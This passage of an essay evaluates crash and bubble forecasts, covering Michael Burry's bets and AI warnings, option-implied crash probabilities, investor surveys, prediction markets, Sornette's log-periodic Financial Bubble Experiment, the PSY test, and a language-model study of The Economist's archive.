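A bet on a general crash also pays out just when the other side is most likely to be bankrupt. Even a safe bet ties up money until it settles. If cash earns 4 percent a year, a trader who is certain there will be no crash will pay only about 96 cents for a "no" share that pays $1 in a year, unless the exchange pays interest on it. The "yes" share can then sell for 4 cents even if every trader thinks a crash is impossible.

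### Michael Burry before 2008

Michael Burry's bet against the US housing market is a famous case of a crash forecast that paid off. In May 2005, his hedge fund, Scion Capital, started buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. A credit default swap works like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium and collects if the bond defaults.

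According to Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010), Burry expected defaults to start rising in 2007, when the low introductory rates on many two-year-old loans would expire. He therefore had a reason for his date, which most crash forecasters lack.

A rise in house prices couldn't bankrupt Burry, because he could lose only the premiums on his swaps, but his investors nearly ended the trade. His fund, Scion, lost 18.4 percent in 2006, while the S&P 500 gained more than 10 percent. The banks that had sold him the swaps also valued them, and Lewis describes the banks as slow to raise the values as mortgages went bad. When investors asked for their money back, Burry used a clause in the fund's terms to lock up the part invested in the swaps, and some investors threatened to sue.

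The swaps paid off in 2007. By June 2008, someone who had invested when the fund opened in November 2000 had gained 489 percent after fees, compared with about 2 percent for the S&P 500. The fund's gain also includes years of successful stock picking. Without the lockup clause, Burry might have had to sell the swaps before they paid off, and the same forecast would have produced a loss.

### Burry's later calls and trades

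Burry's later public calls have a mixed record. In June 2021 he called the market the "Greatest Speculative Bubble of All Time in All Things" and warned of the "mother of all crashes". The S&P 500 was 11 percent lower a year later, so he was right about the direction over that horizon, but its 25 percent fall from peak to low was much smaller than his warning suggested. On January 31, 2023 he posted "Sell." The index fell about 5 percent by mid-March, and on March 30 he wrote that he had been wrong to say it. A year after the post, the index was up 19 percent.

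Burry's trades are much harder to score. Large US fund managers have to report their holdings, including puts, every quarter, but they don't have to report short sales. For a put, the report gives the value of the underlying shares but not the price paid, the strike price or the expiry date. These are some of the puts that his second firm, Scion Asset Management, reported.

| Date of holdings | Puts on | Value of the shares covered | What the price did next |
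|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Tesla | $534 million | Up 26% by mid-October, when he told CNBC he had closed the bet |
| June 2023 | Funds tracking the S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 | $1.6 billion | Down 4% and 3% by the end of September, when he no longer held them |
| March 2025 | Nvidia | $98 million | Down 13% by April 4, then up 46% from March by the end of June, when he no longer held them |
| September 2025 | Palantir and Nvidia | $1.1 billion | Palantir and Nvidia both rose at first |

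Burry could have made or lost money on any of the first three, depending on when he sold. The Nvidia puts of March 2025 are the clearest case, because he would probably have profited by selling in early April and lost money by waiting until June.

The last row shows how misleading the reported values can be. News reports described a $912 million bet against Palantir, a software company whose shares had ended September at $182. Burry replied that he had spent $9.2 million on puts, which gave him the right to sell five million shares at $50 in 2027. The puts cost $1.84 per share. If he held them until they expired, Palantir would have to fall 74 percent from $182 for him to break even, and he would lose the full $9.2 million if it fell only by half.

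A buyer can make such a purchase while thinking a crash is unlikely. If the only alternatives were that Palantir collapses to $25 or stays above $50, the put would pay $25 or nothing, and it would be worth buying if the chance of a collapse were above 1.84/25, or 7.4 percent. Scion had reported managing about $155 million that spring, so the stake was around 6 percent of its assets. A Kelly bettor with no other positions would stake that much if they thought the chance of a collapse was about 13 percent. Scion did have other positions, so this isn't an estimate of what Burry believed.

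### Burry's AI warnings through 2026

At the end of October 2025, Burry hinted that AI was a bubble and added that sometimes "the only winning move is not to play", although his firm already owned the puts. By December 4, 2026, the S&P 500 was 7 percent higher than when he wrote this, and the main chip index was about 30 percent higher, even after falling that autumn. Nvidia was at $187 at the end of September 2025, the date of the holdings that included his puts. It was 30 percent above that price in early October 2026 and 25 percent below it in early December.

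Burry's main argument was about how companies account for AI chips, whose cost they spread over the years they expect to use them. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years reports an expense of $10 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the expense should be $20 billion a year, and reported profits are $10 billion a year too high. Burry estimated that the industry would understate these costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

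Duprey cites the head of a firm that tracks chip rental prices, who said that rents for some older chips had risen after newer ones arrived. This is good evidence that the chips had not become worthless, but it came during a shortage that Nvidia's next generation of chips could end. Nvidia's share price is even weaker evidence about the argument. Part of its fall in November came after the company's chief executive resigned over personal relationships, which has nothing to do with how long chips last.

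Burry closed his fund to outside money in late 2025 and ended its registration with the US regulator, so its quarterly reports stopped. His record for 2026 therefore depends on what he publishes himself. Baystreet.ca's *Why The Big Short's Bet Against AI Might Not Pan Out* lists the software company Oracle among his biggest short positions. Prior's (2026) *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ: NVDA) Calls As A Hedge* reports that in August he added to shorts in Oracle, Palantir, the cloud company Nebius and the machinery maker Caterpillar, and bought December call options on Nvidia.

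A call is the right to buy at a fixed price, so it gains when the share rises. Burry described the calls as a hedge that would gain if AI stocks rallied and his shorts lost money. Someone scoring the Nvidia trade alone would conclude that he was bullish. In early December Nvidia was at about $139, so a call with a strike well above that was nearly worthless, but a hedge normally loses money when the main bet is going well. A fair score would need the size, entry date and exit date of every position.

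### Crash probabilities from option prices

Option prices imply a probability of a crash without any trader having to state one. Suppose a fund that tracks the whole stock market stands at 100. A trader buys a one-year put with a strike of 61 and sells one with a strike of 60, for a net cost of 4.8 cents. The pair pays $1 if the fund ends the year at 60 or below, and nothing if it ends at 61 or above. At 4 percent interest, 4.8 cents today is worth about 5 cents in a year, so the prices imply roughly a 5 percent chance that the fund will end the year down at least 40 percent.

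The crash probability implied by option prices is a risk-neutral probability. It would equal the real chance of a crash if investors didn't mind risk, but they pay extra for a dollar that arrives when most of their other investments have collapsed, so it overstates that chance. In the same way, dividing the price of fire insurance by the value of a house would overestimate the chance of a fire.

To correct for this, an economist has to assume how much investors dislike risk. Ian Martin, in *What Is the Expected Return on the Market?* (2017), considers an investor who tries to maximize the average logarithm of her wealth, as the Kelly bettor does, and is content to keep all her money in the stock market. For her,

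real probability = risk-neutral probability × (1 + market return)/(1 + interest rate)

After a 40 percent fall, Martin's log investor has 60 cents left of each dollar, so the real probability is 0.05 × 0.60/1.04, or 2.9 percent. An investor who dislikes risk more would pay more for the same insurance, so a given option price would imply a smaller chance of a crash. The table assumes a simple market that can fall 40 percent, fall 10 percent or rise 20 percent in a year. The log investor has a risk aversion of 1.

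| Risk aversion | Real chance of a 40% fall | Expected market return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The option prices are the same in every row. Choosing a row therefore requires an assumption about what return investors expect from stocks, which is the joint hypothesis problem again.

The Minneapolis Fed published risk-neutral probabilities of large market moves without correcting them. Its paper *Market-Based Probabilities* (2015) argues that policymakers should want the uncorrected figures, which combine how likely an outcome is with how much people would value extra money if it happened. These figures make sense for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a crash, but they are too easy to beat as a benchmark for forecasters. Anyone can improve on them by subtracting a reasonable insurance premium,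 without knowing anything about the coming year.

In *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, Martin and Ran Shi derived a range for the true probability that a single company's stock will crash. They argue that this probability should be close to the bottom of the range, and found that this lower bound predicted crashes better than company characteristics from earlier research did. Company-level estimates are useful for AI stocks because their risks differ a lot from the market's.

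Puts like these pay according to the price on the day they expire. A forecaster who counts any close below the threshold during the year can therefore give about twice the probability that the options imply and still be consistent with their prices.

### What investors say in surveys

Since 1989, a survey started by Shiller has asked US investors directly for the probability of a catastrophic crash, "like that of October 28, 1929 or October 19, 1987", in the next six months. William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Shiller analyzed 26 years of answers in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (2016). The average answer was about 19 percent, and the median about 10.

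Crashes of that kind are much rarer. In the past hundred years, the Dow Jones Industrial Average has had only three one-day falls at least as large as the one on October 28, 1929, including that one. The other two were in 1987 and March 2020. That is three in about 200 half-years, or 1.5 percent. Someone who forecast a 19 percent chance every half-year would have an expected Brier score of 0.045, compared with 0.015 for someone who always gave the historical rate.

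Goetzmann and his coauthors found that people gave higher probabilities after recent market falls, alarming financial news and even local earthquakes, which suggests that they judge risk partly by how easily a disaster comes to mind. Some of the gap may also arise because the question names two one-day crashes, while some respondents may have been thinking of a slow collapse like those of 2000 to 2002 and 2007 to 2009. Respondents also lose nothing by giving a careless answer. The surveys are therefore a poor benchmark for forecasters, though they are good evidence of how worried investors are.

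### Prediction market prices as a benchmark

Prediction markets are a better benchmark if enough people trade, because they have written rules and real stakes. Polymarket's price for the AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 fell from 12 percent in August to 6 percent on October 10, shortly before the worst of the sell-off. If the daily risk of a burst had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would alone have lowered the price to about 8 percent.

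If the bubble doesn't burst by the deadline, as the contract defines it, that won't prove the 6 percent right. Someone who said 20 percent also expected no burst. Suppose an observer thinks the right figure is equally likely to have been 6 or 20 percent. After a quiet year, her confidence in 6 percent should rise from 50 to

0.94/(0.94 + 0.80) = 54 percent

If the bubble bursts, the probability that the price was the right estimate should fall to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.20), or 23 percent. But events with a 6 percent chance do happen, so the price could still have been the best estimate in October.

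The press often scores these markets as though each price were a yes-or-no prediction. Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, reports that the outcome traders favored came true in 78.8 percent of 467 Nvidia contracts. In October, traders gave an average probability of 77 percent that the shares would end the month above $210, and the shares closed at $204.64. But if the prices are accurate probabilities, favorites at 77 percent should lose almost a quarter of the time. The 78.8 percent is also hard to judge without the favorites' average price, because it would be excellent if that average was 60 cents and poor if it was 95.

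On November 2, with Nvidia at about $208, a contract that paid if the shares touched $160 that month cost 7 cents. The shares fell below $130, and buyers made 14 times their money. The contract's price was reasonable for someone who didn't know the coming week's news, even though it looks like a serious mistake by the market. A model of random price moves with 50 percent volatility gives about a 6 percent chance of the shares touching $160.

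Some prices come from too little trading to represent a crowd's view. Thoelcke reports that traders had exchanged about $10,000 on that set of November contracts and only $102.50 on a related set about Nvidia's price at the end of the month. Armani found the same problem with questions about whether AI spending pays off. By August 2026, traders on the two main prediction markets had exchanged $230 million on contracts about what technology companies were worth, but only $124,000 on contracts about Nvidia's data center revenue and profit margin and Broadcom's AI revenue. One person with a few hundred dollars may be able to move the price in a market that small, so beating that price is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

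Testing whether 6 percent prices are accurate takes many independent contracts. With thirty of them, the chance that five or more pay out is 3 percent if the prices are right and 74 percent if the real probability is 20 percent. The AI bubble contract can't provide thirty independent cases, because its earlier versions, such as the one in Accrue's *AI Industry Downturn by December 31, 2025?*, were about the same boom.

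## Testing bubble detectors in real time

A commentator makes only a few independent crash forecasts in a career. Some researchers have built formulas that look for bubbles in price charts or newspaper articles. They can run a formula on thousands of markets at once, so it should build a record much faster than a person could. But researchers can easily adjust a formula until it fits past crashes, so the best evidence of whether it works is what it indicated before prices fell.

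### The log-periodic model

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, think that bubbles feed on themselves. Rising prices attract imitators, whose buying makes prices rise faster still. In ordinary exponential growth, a price rises by the same percentage every month. In their model, the percentage itself keeps increasing, and the price swings around this trend in oscillations that become quicker towards the end. The formula, called the log-periodic power law, is

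ln P = A + B(T − t)^α + C(T − t)^α cos[ω ln(T − t) + φ]

where P is the price at time t. It has seven parameters:

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| T | The critical time, when this kind of growth has to end |
| A | The logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| B | The size of the rise (negative in a bubble) |
| α | How sharply the rise steepens, usually between 0 and 1 |
| C | The size of the oscillations |
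| ω | How fast the oscillations quicken |
| φ | Where in its cycle each oscillation starts |

If α is 0.5, the growth rate of the trend doubles each time the time left before T falls to a quarter of what it was. The growth rate would be infinite at T, so the trend has to change by then. If ω is 9, each oscillation lasts about half as long as the one before, with peaks at, for example, 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T.

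Researchers estimate T by fitting the curve to past prices. In the theory behind the formula, the hazard of a crash rises as T approaches, but a crash is not certain. Sornette's group also accepts a "less-dramatic leveling off" as the end of a bubble, which makes the forecasts much harder to score.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues set out in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* to test two claims, that they could diagnose bubbles before the bubbles ended and that they could predict a range of dates for the end more accurately than chance. They didn't trust tests on past data, partly because researchers keep changing their methods.

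They kept each forecast in a secret file and posted the file's digital fingerprint, a string of letters and numbers calculated from its contents, on a public server that recorded the date. Changing even one character of the file would have changed the fingerprint. They promised to open every file about six months later, whether or not the forecast had succeeded. They kept the forecasts secret because of concerns about liability, ethics and speculation. Secrecy also prevented traders from defeating a forecast by acting on it.

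To make the forecasts, the researchers scanned thousands of price series and fitted the curve to many overlapping stretches of each. For Brazil's stock index, they tried 212 stretches and found the pattern in 69. They then repeated the fits on artificially varied data and published the ranges containing the middle 60 percent and the middle 90 percent of the estimates for the critical time.

They did not define success in advance, although they acknowledged that a precise definition would have been better. After opening the files, they looked at each asset's largest drawdown, the share of days on which its price rose, and its smoothed growth rate. The first four results follow.

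| Asset | 60% window for the end | What happened | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian stocks | October 27 to November 29, 2009 | Growth stalled; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the 90% window closed | Success |
| Eurozone corporate bonds | October 27, 2009 to January 16, 2010 | Growth had already slowed from 20% to 9% a year; the largest later fall was 0.7% | The bubble ended before the forecast |
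| Gold | November 5, 2009 to February 25, 2010 | Fell 13% in 68 days | Success |
| Cotton | December 31, 2009 to March 16, 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, then rebounded | Partial success or failure |

Brazil was the most convincing case. Its stock index more than doubled in the year before the forecast but rose only about 11 percent in the year after. Gold was less convincing, because it reached a new record about a week after the researchers published their verdict. By September 2011, it was more than 50 percent above its December 2009 peak, so most investors would not call the fall of early 2010 the end of a gold bubble.

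### Later rounds

In May 2010, for the second round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) named seven bubbles and gave end dates for four. For the Nasdaq Composite, they gave a 60 percent window from July 5 to August 12. The index had already peaked on April 23, and it had fallen 17 percent to its summer low by July 2, three days before the window opened. When the researchers opened the file in November, the index had almost returned to its April peak.

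The third round was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles in November 2010 and gave end dates for 25, bringing the three-round total to 38 bubbles and 33 sets of dates. They later gave the forecasts "somewhat subjective" scores of 1, 0 or −1. On timing, 15 forecasts got a 1, five got a 0 and three got a −1. The published table shows no timing score for the other two.

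The 15 successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of November 10, the last day of data in the analysis. Stocks, metals, crops and the Australian dollar all fell together, so the successes count as closer to one success than to 15. The timing also made success easier, because 23 of the 90-percent windows had started by November 10. Some of the corrections may have begun before the researchers sealed the file on November 11.

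Later prices show how much the scores depend on the definition of an end:

- The Nasdaq-100 forecast got a 1 for timing. The index dipped by about 5 percent in November 2010, but by late April 2011 it was roughly 10 percent higher than when the researchers made the forecast.
- The cotton forecast also got a 1. Its 60 percent window was only two days long, November 12 and 13, and cotton did fall sharply that month. By March it was above $2 a pound, more than a third above its November peak.
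- The silver forecast got a 0. The 90 percent window ended on November 29, but silver rose by more than half by late April. It then lost about a quarter of its value in the first week of May.

Silver began to fall just as the researchers opened the file. They had good reason to call silver a bubble, but they expected it to end five months before it did.

### Unstable fits and flexible success

A common criticism of the log-periodic model is that very different critical times can fit the same prices almost equally well. For example, if a price has doubled over the past two years, a curve without oscillations could have a critical time three months away and an α of 0.5, or nine months away and an α of 0.2. If A and B make the two curves match at both ends of the two years, the curves never differ by more than about half a percent in between. Stock prices often move more than that in a day,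 so the trend alone can't show which critical time is right. The oscillations are supposed to show this, but a flexible curve can also fit oscillations to random movements.

Sornette's group addressed this by publishing ranges based on many fits instead of a single date. In 2013, Sornette and Vladimir Filimonov rewrote the formula so that a computer has to search over three parameters instead of four, which makes the fits more stable. This makes the best curve easier to find, but it can't add information that the prices don't contain. The width of the published ranges is also hard to trust. Gold's 90 percent window in the first round lasted almost eleven months, while cotton's 60 percent window in the third lasted two days.

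Critics also object that the successes are too easy to claim. Under the random model of prices from earlier sections, an index with 20 percent volatility has a better than even chance of falling 5 percent from a recent high within any six weeks. A forecaster who counts such a dip as the end of a bubble would often be right by luck. Sornette and colleagues replied that they deliberately chose moderate bubbles because major crashes come only once or twice a decade. A reliable test on major crashes would take longer than an academic career. Testing on moderate bubbles is therefore reasonable, but success with small corrections doesn't show that the method can date large crashes.

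The group also changed its method after the first round, introducing a "bubble index" that would have excluded the failed bond forecast. It is reasonable to revise a method after a mistake, but the revised method then needs its own track record.

Some openly published forecasts also failed. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a version of the model for falling markets to predict a severe decline in US stocks lasting into the first half of 2004, but the S&P 500 rose 26 percent in 2003.

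### A test for explosive prices

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a more modest method, which economists often call the PSY test. It looks for explosive growth but doesn't try to predict when the growth will end. Let y be the logarithm of a price after inflation. The basic regression is

this month's change in y = μ + β × (last month's y) + error

If β is zero, the price is a random walk, possibly with a steady upward trend. If β is above zero, the gains themselves tend to grow. With a β of 0.03, each month's gain tends to be 3 percent larger than the last, so the monthly gain doubles in about two years.

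To test a given month, a researcher runs the regression on windows of data that start at different dates but all end in that month. The month's result is the strongest evidence of a positive β from any of these windows. If the result is above a threshold calculated from simulated random walks, the month counts as explosive. The researcher then repeats the test for the next month. An explosive period begins when the result rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back below, so the end date comes from prices that have already stopped accelerating.

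An earlier version of the test, which Phillips, Yu and Yangru Wu published in 2011, always started the window in the first month. A window that contains an old boom and crash can make a new boom look ordinary, so the newer version tries many starting dates.

The test has a built-in delay because a few months of rapid price rises could be luck rather than explosive growth. Phillips, Shi and Yu suggest ignoring any signal that lasts fewer periods than roughly the logarithm of the number of observations. With fifty years of monthly data, that means waiting about six months for confirmation.

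The test's record on the dot-com boom depends on the version of the test and the data. The 2011 paper dated the start of the Nasdaq's explosive growth to mid-1995, more than a year before Greenspan's speech. The index was then at about 1,000, below its low in the 2002 crash, so an investor who sold at the signal could never have bought back at a lower price. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applies the newer version to monthly data from 1975 to 2025 and detects only the last phase of the boom. A signal close to the peak would have been much more useful, but an investor in the 1990s could not have known which result to trust.

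Prices can also grow explosively without a bubble. A fairly priced share can rise faster and faster if investors keep learning that its profits will grow more quickly than they thought, or if they require lower and lower returns. Like any other test of mispricing, this one is subject to the joint hypothesis problem.

### Tests of AI stocks

The PSY test has produced different results for individual AI stocks and the wider market. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026), in *From Innovation to Speculation*, found clear signs of exuberance in most of the Magnificent Seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. But *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* found no explosive period in the Nasdaq Composite between 2020 and 2025. Both results can be correct because the Nasdaq Composite contains thousands of companies, many with little connection to AI.

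The 2011 version of the test assumes constant volatility, which *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) identifies as a problem for testing single stocks. Nvidia and Broadcom have alternated between calm and turbulent periods, and a large rise in a turbulent period can look explosive even if the price is a random walk. Researchers can adjust the threshold for changing volatility, but the result then depends on how they adjust it.

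Another difficulty is that "AI" covers very different businesses. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that no single test can settle whether AI is a bubble, because chip makers may have large cash flows while private AI companies rely on optimistic valuations and circular financing.

Nvidia's shares were well above their end-of-2025 price in early October 2026 but well below it by early December. Someone who sold at the end of 2025 because of the signs of exuberance would have looked wrong for most of 2026 and right by December. The Nasdaq Composite, which had shown no explosive growth, was about 4 percent higher on December 4 than at the end of 2025, despite falling that autumn. These outcomes fit the test results, but they are only one episode. The test also did not forecast that prices would fall by December, so their fall can't count as a successful prediction.

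### Reading 170 years of *The Economist*

Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge looked for evidence of bubbles in news articles instead of prices. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they used a language model to analyze about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, about 468,000 of which substantially discussed financial markets. The model scored each article on several signs of speculation, and the researchers combined the scores in three statistical models.

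Financial journalists warned far too often. On average, their articles implied a 20 percent chance of a major collapse within six months, and Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that the implied chance never fell below 12 percent. Such collapses happened 5.7 percent of the time, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). A forecaster who always said 20 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.054 for one who always said 5.7 percent. The investors in Shiller's surveys were about as pessimistic as the journalists.

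Even so, unusually intense warnings did contain information. 中财网 reports that the researchers compared their index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries and that it detected 74 percent of the bubble periods. Judging that figure also requires the rate of false alarms. Suppose a tenth of all months belong to bubbles and the index flags 74 percent of them. A flagged month then has a 62 percent chance of belonging to a bubble if the index also flags 5 percent of the other months, but a 29 percent chance if it flags 20 percent of the other months.

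The choice of "known" bubbles also affects the results, because people usually call a boom a bubble after it ends badly. A language model trained on recent text also contains information about how the dot-com boom ended, which could affect how it scores an article from 1999. It lacks this information about 2026, so its accuracy on past bubbles may overstate its accuracy now. The historical results are comparable to real forecasts only if the researchers set the index's weights for each year using only earlier data.

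For September 2026, one of the three models put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 percent, compared with 94 percent before the dot-com crash. The other two put it at about 40 percent (The Intellectualist, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, 2026). All three models used the same articles, so the gap comes from the statistics and not from what journalists wrote. The archive ran from 1843 to 2013 (Techkoll, *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent*, 2026), so the 2026 figure also depends on how well the researchers extended the index beyond 2013.

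None of the three figures is the probability of a crash. London Business School nevertheless advised leaders to prepare for one in its article about the study by Grotteria and Othen (2026), *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. The evidence about timing is much weaker than that headline suggests. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) reports that crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 percent, but this helps predict a crash by a given date only if they followed within a stated time. The implied forecasts of a collapse did cover a fixed period of six months, and they were far too high.

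The study's other result about future prices is modest. 中财网 reports that the index reduced errors by 11 percent when forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months. If the usual error is 25 percentage points, the index lowers it to about 22 points if the 11 percent refers to the error, or about 24 if it refers to the squared error. That is a real improvement for a one-year forecast, but most of the uncertainty remains.

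Nobody can score the 97 percent figure either, because no agreed event would settle whether AI stocks were in a bubble in September. The economist Owen Lamont, who had earlier doubted there was an AI bubble, recently put the chance of a bubble in US stocks at 70 percent. If prices recover, all of these forecasters can say that the bubble is still growing or was never certain.

### What sealing leaves open

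Chip stocks peaked on October 6, 2026, and the Financial Times reported on the *Economist* study in mid-November. A September reading of 97 percent would have been an impressive warning, but most readers learned of it after prices had fallen. If the researchers had published a digital fingerprint of the result in September, anyone could have checked later that they had not adjusted the models in October.

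A fingerprint alone doesn't prevent selective publication. Someone could seal twelve files, each predicting a crash in a different month, and open only the one that turned out to be right. Sornette's group guarded against this by publishing all its fingerprints in one place and promising to open every file, so readers would notice if any stayed sealed. Readers still had to trust that the group was not running a similar experiment elsewhere.

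A sealed forecast can still be vague, so the file has to contain the rule for judging success. For the Nasdaq-100 in November 2010, the forecast could have been a 60 percent chance that the highest close before the file was opened would fall between November 5 and November 29. That forecast would have failed, because the index reached higher levels in 2011. If all 25 forecasts had taken this form, with the same 60 percent chance, and been well calibrated, about 15 of the peaks should have fallen inside their windows.

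Even with a clear rule, the 25 assets would have provided fewer than 25 independent tests, and only about two if their results had a correlation of 0.5. At that rate, with two rounds a year, collecting thirty independent tests would take seven and a half years, and almost all of them would involve small corrections rather than crashes.
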